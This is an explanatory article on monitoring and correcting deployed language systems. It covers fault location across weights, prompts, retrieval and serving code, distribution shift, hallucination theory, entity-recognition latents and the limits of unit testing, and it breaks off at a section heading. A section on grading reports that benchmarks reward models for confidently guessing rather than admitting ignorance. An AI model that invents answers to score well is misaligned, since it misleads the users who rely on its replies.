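# Monitoring and correcting self-supervised language systems after deployment, including their behaviour on inputs absent from training data

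## What self-supervised language systems are and why their errors are hard to locate

A language model is a program that takes text and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Training sets the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which determine these probabilities. Most of that training is self-supervised, meaning that the correct answer is the next token in an existing document, so nobody has to label the text. Companies use these models for customer support, search, programming and other tasks, and combine them with instructions, documents and software. The model and these additions together form a language system.

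People who maintain a language system after release have to find its wrong outputs, work out what caused them, and correct them without damaging the system's other behaviour. With ordinary software, they would compare the program with its specification. A language model's training text can't serve as a specification because people wrote it for other purposes.

### Next-token training and post-training

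Take the sentence "Refunds take five days" and suppose that each word is one token. Training turns it into three exercises. After "Refunds" the target is "take"; after "Refunds take" it is "five"; after "Refunds take five" it is "days". The training loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually followed:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

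$\theta$ stands for the weights, $T$ for the number of predicted tokens, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. If the model gives the three targets probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the three terms are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the loss is their mean, 1.07. Training adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If the probability of "five" rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and the other two stay the same, the loss falls to 0.48.

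A low loss means that the model predicts what people wrote, whether or not they were right. Izzo (2026) makes this precise in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. If a model could represent any function, its loss would be lowest when its probabilities equalled the frequencies in the training text. If "Refunds take" occurs a hundred times in that text, followed by "five" sixty times and by "ten" thirty times, the probabilities that minimise the loss are 0.6 and 0.3, whatever any particular shop's policy is.

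Real models only partly reach this ideal. Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, a research family with public training data and between 70 million and 12 billion weights, with counts from that data. The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly on 20% of a sample spread across text lengths and frequencies, but elsewhere the match ranged down to complete disagreement. The counts are of little help for most longer inputs, because a string of twenty or more tokens rarely occurs twice. Pythia is small by current standards and the whole sample came from the training text, so the 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for a commercial assistant. The result still shows that a language model is not a lookup table in which an engineer could find the faulty entry.

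A model with only this training continues text, and a plausible continuation of a customer's question may be another customer's question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. One common step, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same objective but changes the data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes it as next-token prediction on a much smaller set of better text. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 31 billion weights on past support conversations from Keeta, a food-delivery service belonging to the Chinese company Meituan. They counted the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model used order data and tool results as context but was not trained to imitate them. Other post-training methods use reward signals, which are scores for outputs. Post-training therefore adds judgements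 of what a good answer is, but only for the situations it samples. At Keeta, the remaining failures clustered in rare situations and were discovered only once the model was in use.

### One wrong answer, several possible faults

A customer asks an online shop's support assistant how long a refund takes. The shop pays refunds within five days, but the assistant answers ten. The error could have come from any part of the system.

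| Part | What it contributes | How it could yield "ten days" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Next-token probabilities | The correct policy is in the input, but "ten" still gets the higher probability |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions | The prompt quotes last year's policy |
| Retrieval | Documents that a search step adds to the input | The search returns the policy for another country |
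| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as an order lookup | The lookup returns somebody else's order |
| Settings | Length limits, and the temperature, which governs how often the system picks a less probable token | "Five" was more probable, and a high temperature let "ten" through |
| Serving code | Software that joins the pieces into one input, runs the model and reads its output | The code cuts off the end of a long input, and the policy with it |

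The customer sees the same words each time, but the repairs are unrelated and often belong to different departments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that different people fix retrieval and generation failures, using different tools. It is also possible that nothing in the table is at fault. If the shop changed its policy yesterday, "ten" is right and the answer key is out of date.

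Faults outside the weights can be large. In a test described in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of serving the Kimi K2 model, the model should have made more than 1,200 tool calls, but only 218 worked. The main problem was in how the serving program, vLLM, worked with the model's chat template, the code that turns a conversation into a single string of text. Fixing this raised the number of working calls to around 1,000 without retraining. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to misuse of decoding parameters, the settings that control how the system picks each token. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found a spread of 4.8 points in overall quality and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics test.

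How often each part causes errors is much less certain. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 705 failures that users of three open model families reported on GitHub up to April 2025. In 239 of them, the program ran but its output was wrong. The paper traces 67 of these to incompatible software versions, 63 to incorrect settings, 41 to defects in the code that converts text to tokens and back, and 35 to numerical precision, including quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts 150 incidents by the component where each began, and attributes 25.3% to retrieval, 20.7% to generation, 19.3% to tools, and the rest to coordination and data exchange between components.

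Neither set of figures gives the share of wrong answers that originate in the weights. People open GitHub issues when they suspect broken software, and Yu and colleagues' list of causes has no category for a falsehood the model learned. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that involved at least two interacting components and already had a documented cause, and their company data came from a handful of organisations. The two studies give good reason to inspect the rest of the system before retraining a model, but they don't support much beyond that.

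Errors are even harder to locate when they cross components. A component can pass on a small mistake that violates none of its own checks, so the failure appears later in the system. *SETA* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing a statistical method for attributing failures to components. The search is also harder for the many operators who rent a model over the internet and see only its replies. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public site for comparing models, acknowledges that its team cannot verify whether a closed system's response comes from the model alone or also from hidden processing, routing or tools.

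### Three standards of error

An error is an output that falls short of a standard. A support assistant's output can be judged against the facts, the operator's instructions and the user's need. These standards usually agree, but they can conflict. Suppose a shop's refunds arrive in five days, but it tells its assistant to quote ten to leave a margin. The accurate answer would break the instruction, and following the instruction would mislead the customer. Neither answer would meet the need of a customer whose refund went to a closed bank account.

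Jiang and colleagues describe a real conversation in which a customer in Saudi Arabia had cancelled a late order and wanted to know where the money was. The assistant could not tell which order the customer meant, so it sent the only reply the company's procedure allowed in that situation, a request to pick the order from a list. The list suggested an order from the wrong merchant. The company's inspection process classed the conversation as correct. The assistant had followed the operator's instructions and said nothing false about the refund, but the customer learned nothing about the refund in the 45 seconds that the log covers. This conversation would count as a success if scored on compliance and as a failure if scored on customer satisfaction, so an error record is of little use unless it specifies the standard.

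Business rules at Keeta change while a model is in service, so a reply that was right under one version can be wrong under the next. Jiang and colleagues therefore judge each conversation against the rules in force when it took place. They also allow the verdict "inconclusive" because no program can certify a whole conversation as correct, a problem software testers describe as a missing test oracle.

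### Distribution, distribution shift and slice

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. Training texts, test questions and real users' requests each have a different distribution. Nobody can write these distributions down for language, so engineers work with samples such as logged requests. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those used in training or testing. When the difference grows over time, engineers call it drift. A shop that opens in a new country causes a sudden shift, while new slang or new products cause drift. An assistant can also cause a shift, because its earlier replies become part of its later inputs. For example, a model that asks clumsy questions will receive confused answers that were rare in its training conversations.

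A changed refund policy is a different case because the customers' questions stay the same while the right answer changes. A monitor that compares only the questions would not detect the change.

A slice is a defined subset of inputs, such as one language or one customer group, whose quality engineers measure separately. An overall average can hide poor quality in a slice. For example, if 95% of a shop's requests are in English, with errors in 2% of answers, and 5% are in Arabic, with errors in 20%, the overall error rate is 2.9%, which looks low. If the Arabic share then grows to 25%, the overall rate rises to 6.5%, although the system answers in each language as well as before. At Keeta, one type of request made up 37.8% of conversations in an early snapshot, and the service covered seven regions. A training sample in proportion to traffic would have contained few of the rarer cases, so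 Jiang and colleagues divided their training budget by region and type of request.

### What self-supervision changes for maintenance

An older kind of spam filter might be trained on 50,000 emails that people had marked as spam or not spam. If it blocks invoices, an engineer can look up the invoices in the training set, find that somebody marked 200 of them as spam, correct the marks and retrain the filter. An engineer can't correct a self-supervised model's answers about refunds this way, because the model wasn't trained for that task and its training data has no labelled answers to check. Conversations used in post-training are a partial exception, since a company that assembled them can inspect them, as Keeta did. An operator who rents a finished model usually has neither the original training data nor these conversations.

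Even an engineer who has the training data can seldom trace a behaviour to one example. Every example adjusts the same weights, so the preference for "ten" over "five" may be the sum of small effects from many documents, few of them about refunds. Training data attribution methods estimate which texts influenced an output most. These estimates are hard to check because the definitive test is to change the data and retrain the model, which took about 5,700 GPU hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that a single type of method may give an incomplete view of what influenced a model. Izzo writes that a precise account of where in the data a model's capabilities come from "remains elusive".

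The other big change is that many products can share one self-supervised model, and therefore its flaws. *Managing ML Pipelines* (Orr, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) described this pattern before today's assistants, in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or things. Companies fed the same embeddings into many separate models for search or recommendation. The embeddings came from self-supervised training on text that nobody had labelled or curated by hand, and they represented rare things poorly. Any weakness in an embedding reached every product that used it, as did any repair. Orr and colleagues also warned that a product could start to make wrong predictions when engineers updated the embedding but not the product's own model.

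A general language model takes this further. In 2021 each product still had its own model on top of the embedding, often with labelled data for its task. Today a product may consist of a prompt and some documents around a model that thousands of other products share. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Model Supply Chain* that applications may inherit the vulnerabilities and biases of the models they use. A developer's new version of the model may remove a fault that the operator could not have fixed, but it may also change answers that were fine.

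### The order of work

Engineers maintain a language system in six steps. They test it on inputs chosen in advance, then watch live traffic for failures that nobody anticipated. They trace each failure to a part of the system, correct that part, and check that the correction works without making previously correct answers wrong. They then release the new version in stages and keep a way to return to the old one.

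Teams under pressure are most tempted to skip tracing a failure to its source, because retraining the model or adding a line to the prompt feels like progress. Jiang and colleagues explain that if engineers train a model on failures caused by a broken order lookup, the model learns to work around the lookup and continues to do so after the tool is repaired. Keeta uses a failure as training material only after an investigation has attributed it to the model.

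## What models do with inputs absent from their training data

Customers of an online shop constantly write messages that nobody has written before. A model produces a continuation for all of them, but its training text is more relevant to some than to others. An input can be absent from the training data in at least six senses, each of which leads to different errors.

| Sense of "absent" | Example from a refund conversation | What training still offers |
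|---|---|---|
| A new sentence made of familiar parts | A question about a purple kettle that somebody's aunt returned on Tuesday | Many similar sentences |
| A rare or unknown name | A question about a small courier firm | Text about courier firms in general |
| An event after the training cutoff, the date of the newest training text | A refund rule that changed last week | Older text that supports the old rule |
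| A token hardly seen in training | A strange username that has a token of its own | Almost nothing about that token |
| A familiar task with altered rules | Counting five working days where the weekend is Friday and Saturday | Many examples that count from Monday to Friday |
| A new group of users | Customers in a country where the shop has just opened | Conversations with other customers |

Most inputs are new in the first sense. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different strings of 20 tokens, and Izzo's counts showed that strings of that length rarely occur twice even in a large collection. Models usually handle a new sentence about a kettle well because its words and grammar are familiar. An engineer who calls an input out-of-distribution therefore has to say in what respect it is new. A request can be new in several respects at once, as when a customer in a new country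 asks about an unknown courier.

### Every input gets a full set of probabilities

A model doesn't reject unfamiliar text. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks an unknown word into familiar fragments, usually down to single bytes if necessary. The network then computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

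$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the probabilities add up to one. Both facts hold even when the training text contained nothing similar to the input.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "five", "ten" and "seven", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores were 12, 11 and 10, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Even if a network gave low scores to every token whenever an input was strange, softmax would remove that information.

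The shape of the distribution over next tokens is also an unreliable sign of whether the model knows the answer. Nearly equal probabilities may mean that the model has no basis for an answer, but they also occur when many wordings would do equally well, as at the start of a greeting. "I don't know" is itself a string of ordinary tokens, and the model has to find it more probable than the start of an answer.

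Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, noted that a model that gives every string a positive probability will sometimes output a false one. That probability could be tiny, so it matters more in practice how often this happens, which depends on the sense in which the input is new. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

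### Tokens with almost no training

An unknown courier's name consists of fragments that appear in other words in the training data, but a few tokens hardly appear there at all. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, often by collecting frequent strings from one body of text. If they then train the model on different text, some of those strings hardly ever occur in it.

Each token enters the network as an embedding, and training adjusts an embedding mainly when its token occurs. The embedding of a token that never occurs stays close to its random starting values, so the network receives an essentially arbitrary signal. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had such a token for the Reddit username in the title. When asked to repeat it, the model output "distribute". An engineer with access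 to the vocabulary can look for such tokens by asking the model to repeat every entry.

### Unknown names

When asked about an unknown name, a model may decline to answer or invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined models' internals to find what distinguishes the two responses. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

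They then used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, at the last token of each name. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite the activations as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any given text. Researchers call each entry in the list a latent, or more loosely a feature. The team scored each latent by subtracting how often it was active on known names from how often it was active on unknown ones. A latent active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85.

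Some latents were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" activated the top known-entity latent, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the top unknown-entity latent. Likewise, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the known-entity latent, and the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-entity latent.

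To test whether these latents affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the assistant version of the two-billion-weight model. Each latent corresponds to a direction in the activations, which the team could strengthen or remove. When they strengthened the unknown-entity direction, the model declined almost every question. When they removed it from the weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent a fact about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom the unaltered model had declined to discuss. The unknown-entity direction also affected how the model retrieves facts. When it was strong, certain attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, drew less on a name.

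The sparse autoencoders were trained on activations from the base model, the version before post-training. Next-token training had therefore already produced a signal that separates familiar from unfamiliar names, and post-training seems to have connected it to refusals. The removal experiment is better evidence that the signal matters in normal use, because the strengthening experiments added a vector about twice as large as the activations. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1, and all these models are small by current standards.

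Anthropic found a related mechanism in its assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises it as known-entity features that suppress a default refusal. When asked which sport Michael Jordan played, Claude answered "Basketball" because his name suppressed the refusal. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it did not know, because nothing suppressed the refusal.

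This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he had not written. His name had activated some of the known-entity features, which held back the refusal, and the model output a plausible title. When researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They had to use interventions much larger than the normal activations, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

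A support assistant can make the same mistake about a famous courier's little-known arrangement with one shop. A model's weights can also store false information about familiar names. The forum post reports that Gemma, working in Arabic, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that its entity features could still be used to steer the model around this wrong answer.

Asking the model whether it knows a name is unreliable. In tests by Ferrando and colleagues, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Another latent, measured before the answer began, carried some information about errors. Given one wrong and one right answer, it would rank the wrong one as more uncertain about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Engineers can use such signals to flag risky requests, but this one would miss many errors.

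### Facts that appear once

The entity experiments explain how a model comes to answer or decline. Kalai and colleagues address the more basic question of why a model trained only on true statements would produce false ones.

Kalai and colleagues begin by comparing writing with judging. Suppose a model judges statements by accepting those to which it gives a probability above a set threshold, and that half the test statements are valid and half are random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging, minus some corrections. Spelling mistakes are easy to tell from correct spelling, so models rarely make them. A stranger's real birthday looks just like the 364 false ones, so the model judges little better than chance and makes many errors when writing.

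For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, of which 800 are about 100 famous people and the other 200 are about 200 people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, although two thirds of the people appear only once.

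The Good–Turing estimate takes the share of items seen exactly once as the probability that the next item will be new. The people who appear once therefore help to estimate how many people the collection has missed, though they are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Here, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people outside the collection. The model has no information about their birthdays, but it gives a date anyway because it has learned that texts about people usually do.

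The theorem puts a lower limit on the error rate:

$$E \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $E$ is the share of false outputs, $s$ the singleton rate and $N$ the number of training examples. $K$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. The limit holds with probability at least 99%.

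With a singleton rate of 20% and a million examples, the corrections subtract about half a percentage point for the term with $K$ and almost 12 points for the term with $N$, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% even with perfect calibration. With 100 million examples it is 18%. The common summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors, is accurate only for very large collections. A counterpart to the theorem shows that, in the same idealised setting, some calibrated model has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the limit is not needlessly pessimistic.

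Several of the assumptions fail for a working assistant. The first, that the facts have no pattern, is true of birthdays but not of refund periods, where law and custom make some answers much more likely. The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same distinction between one-off details, which cause unavoidable errors, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which don't.

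The Good–Turing proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also assumes independent samples. Text is copied between web pages, so a false birthday repeated on fifty pages would not count as a singleton. The main theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors. According to the paper, the flaws in real data are likely to raise the error rate, as are differences between users' questions and the training questions. The second effect is plausible in general, but a service whose users ask mostly about celebrities could have a lower error rate than the limit suggests.

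The lower limit on a model's error rate depends most on its calibration. The next-token loss favours calibrated base models, and a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning showed good calibration only before. Once post-training makes a model decline to answer more often than its training text would, the calibration error $\delta$ can grow and the lower limit can fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never invent a fact, though it would be much less useful.

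An operator can't easily use the theorem to make a forecast. A developer can estimate $\delta$ by comparing training samples with the model's own output, but an operator usually has no training samples. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, and they note that its miscalibration term depends on a true distribution that is often unobservable. The theorem is most useful for deciding what to test first, namely arbitrary details about people, products and places that few texts mention.

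### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training can teach a model to decline, but models still invent answers, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A birthday guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so even a random guess has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains an invention.

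They propose to state a confidence target $t$ in each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9, an error costs nine points. The random birthday now has an expected score of about −9, while an answer with a 95% chance of being right still earns half a point on average.

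Ranking models by accuracy alone can produce an order that few operators would choose. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors.

The argument is weakest in the step from benchmarks to training. The survey of ten benchmarks shows what they reward, but it doesn't measure how much developers' pursuit of high scores changes the models. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Some developers also train models to refuse rather than guess. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google included examples that encourage refusals when it trained Gemma 2. An operator can avoid the problem in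 its own tests by penalising wrong answers in proportion to the harm they would do to customers.

### Events after the training cutoff

A model's weights don't update when facts change. If a shop shortens its refund period after the training cutoff, the training text still supports the old figure, perhaps many times. A mechanism that responds to unknown names may not help, because the shop's name is familiar. The model can then give an outdated answer with high probability and no sign of doubt. It may also get events from shortly before the cutoff wrong, because few people had written about them by then.

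New names are easier to detect than new facts about names already in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents on 283 song titles released after the models' cutoff. As expected, the unknown-entity latents were active more often and the known-entity latents less often. They acknowledged that some titles might overlap with older text, since songwriters reuse common phrases.

Retrieval addresses missing knowledge by putting current facts into the input, but the new text may still be harder for the model to use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which reading comprehension fell as passages diverged from their wording at the time of pretraining, by 70% in the worst case. The test supplied the passages, so a shop that rewrites its policy page could have this problem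 even if it includes the new page in the input.

### New groups of users

Customers' requests also change with time and place. Seegmiller and Preum built LENS, a framework that measures how such changes affect models fine-tuned on earlier requests. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept only the first request and reply from each English conversation.

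The researchers created 192 pairs of training data and later test data. In 64 pairs, the training requests came from earlier periods than the test requests. In 56, the training and test requests came from different groups of users, defined by when people first used the service and how much they used it. In the remaining 72, the requests came from different locations, out of nine that included California, Paris and Tokyo. The pairs used 27 distinct training sets. The researchers fine-tuned three base models, with between 7 and 14 billion weights, on each set, which produced 81 models.

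For each pair they also trained an "oracle model" on data from the test setting itself. Both models answered the same 100 test requests, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which reply was better or declared a tie. They measured shift mainly with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower values mean more shift, and random samples from the same English data scored 0.96.

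| What changed | Pairs | Mean MAUVE | Losses to the rival | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average of the loss column, meaning that the model with unmatched training data gave the worse reply in an average of 73% of comparisons. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73% or that 73% of replies were wrong. A model could answer every question correctly and still lose every comparison if the other model's replies were slightly better.

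Time had a modest effect. A model with older training data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, although the gap tended to widen as the data aged. Part of the gap came from the design of the comparison, because the other model was trained on requests from every period up to and including the test period.

The results for user groups and locations are much more extreme, and the shift measures don't fully explain them. User groups differed less than time periods did on MAUVE, yet models trained on other data were outperformed twice as often. One possible explanation is repetition. Seegmiller and Preum observed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so a model trained on the same group could have seen near copies of the test requests. They removed exact overlaps, but that would not remove variants of a template. They also measured the shift between random samples but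 did not report comparing models trained on those samples, which would have shown how often one model does worse than another without any shift.

Seegmiller and Preum also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. It hardly changed between settings. They suspect that pretraining had already exposed the models to similar text. If so, most of these requests were new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

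LENS therefore applies most directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' conversations and then opens in another country. Such a company would benefit from sampling requests from the new market early and checking quality there separately. The experiment did not test a general assistant with broad post-training, so its 73% can't be used as an estimate for one.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

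In the remaining sense of "absent", every word is familiar but the task isn't. A customer might ask for the fifth working day in a country with a Friday and Saturday weekend. A model that has learned how to count working days can apply the new rule, but one that has only learned what answers usually look like will probably count Monday to Friday as working days.

Earlier experiments found that models tend strongly towards familiar answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding steps were the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions. Accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers, and it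 fell by up to 65% when they added one clause that looked relevant but wasn't.

Both studies used models whose training data outsiders could not inspect. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks that transform strings of letters. They examined chain-of-thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The models did well on tasks like those in training but failed as the type of task, the length or the format moved further from the training examples. The researchers concluded that the written steps reproduced patterns from the training data. The finding is clear for these models because the researchers controlled the data, but a tiny model trained on one kind of puzzle may generalise much less than one trained on a large share of the web.

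The same limits may not apply to recent models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover the rules of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another.

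A harness is the software that connects the model to the environment and manages the record of earlier moves. The standard harness works the same way for every developer's model, so its 62.7% is the score to compare with other models. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The two scores date from the same day, and the 37-point difference between them came from the harness, not from an improvement in the weights. Reports of how a language system handles new tasks therefore have to specify the harness as well as the model.

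The rise is hard to explain as recall of stored answers, since the foundation keeps the test environments private. Developers could still have trained their models on similar games, so that the format was familiar even though the particular rules were new. Recall also seems a poor explanation for a smaller example. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", but Kalai and colleagues found that the same company's reasoning model, R1, counted correctly by spelling the word out. If the two models had similar training data, as they assume, the intermediate steps made the difference.

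The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. The cipher and mathematics experiments measure how much worse a model does when a familiar task is changed, while ARC-AGI-3 measures how often a system succeeds at tasks designed to be new. A model can do well on ARC-AGI-3 and still make more mistakes on an altered task than on the familiar one. The losses measured in older models are a poor guide to how much current models lose, but the design of those experiments is still useful. An engineer can give the same system both the ordinary working-day question and the altered one and compare the results.

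### Why absence is hard to verify

Most developers don't publish their training text, so an outsider can't search it for a given input. Even with access, a search for matching strings can miss the same content in different words, as Seegmiller and Preum point out.

A model's answers don't show whether a fact was in its training data either. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's 2001 dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, but the correct ones may still have been in the training data. A correct answer may also be a lucky guess, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge about their own labels.

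To test models on inputs absent from their training data, researchers use events after the training cutoff, invented names or unpublished tasks, or they train a model on data they control. The last method gives the firmest evidence, but usually about small models. The others leave some doubt about whether the input was really absent, because an invented name may belong to a real person and a developer may add newer text during post-training. Operators can more easily check the narrower question of whether an input resembles their own logged requests, test questions and fine-tuning examples.

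## Why unit tests fit language models badly, and which tests work

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one a programmer expects. For example, an online shop might have a function that takes the date of a return and computes when the refund is due. If the shop pays within five working days, the function should return Monday 12 October for an item returned on Monday 5 October 2026, and the test fails if it gives any other date. Programmers often keep thousands of such tests, run them after every change, and hold back a release if any test fails.

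Unit testing assumes that somebody has specified the right behaviour, that each input has one right output, that the program always gives the same output for the same input, and that programmers can test its parts separately. A language model violates each assumption to some degree, so engineers have to build most of its tests differently.

### Many right answers and no specification

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts software that computes tax returns with software that captions photographs. A tax return is either right or wrong, and a program that got it right for 98% of users would have a bug. Developers use machine learning for captions because nobody can write down a rule that separates good captions from bad ones, and they judge the result by how often people find it good enough. They might be happy with 30% on a hard task and consider 99% merely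 acceptable on another. One bad caption therefore doesn't show that the software is broken.

Ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either, as Kästner and colleagues admit. Most of it comes with informal documentation that covers part of its behaviour. But its programmers can usually say what a function should do with a given input, whereas the developers of a captioning model often can't, and might disagree with each other.

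A test oracle is the means of deciding whether an output is correct. For the shop's date function, the oracle is a comparison with 12 October. The shop's support assistant could correctly tell a customer "within five working days", "by next Monday" or the same thing in Arabic, so comparing its reply with one stored sentence would reject most correct replies. Searching for the word "five" would accept an incorrect reply such as "Refunds used to take five days but now take ten". The difficulty of finding a suitable oracle is called the oracle problem. Engineers mostly get around it by asking a narrower question about the output that a program or a person can answer reliably.

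### Parts that work alone but not together

Kästner and colleagues discuss an image captioning system with three models. The first detected objects in a photograph, the second wrote 500 candidate sentences about them, and the third ranked the sentences. The system captioned one photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although it showed no computer. Researchers studying the system then corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and giving full confidence to every object that was in the photograph. The new caption was worse, because it described a person in glasses holding the bear when there was no person in the photograph.

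Kästner and colleagues suggest that the second model scored a person in glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear in glasses. Whatever the cause, a unit test of the detector would have shown an improvement. In the tax program, correcting one component can reveal a fault elsewhere, but it can't make a correct component wrong.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called the general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), and engineers still use the phrase. In the models they worked on, which combined many input signals, a change in the values of one signal may change how the model uses all the others when it is next trained. Changes to settings or to the choice of data can have the same effect. They add that improving one of several combined models can lower overall accuracy if its remaining errors coincide more often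 with those of the other models.

The principle also applies to prompts. The model reads every instruction as part of one input, so a sentence about friendly tone can alter an answer about refunds. "Everything" is an exaggeration, though. *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht's account of testing at Airbnb, reports that more than half of the outputs from different candidate versions were identical strings. Most changes leave many answers unchanged, but engineers can't tell which ones without running the new version.

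### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs

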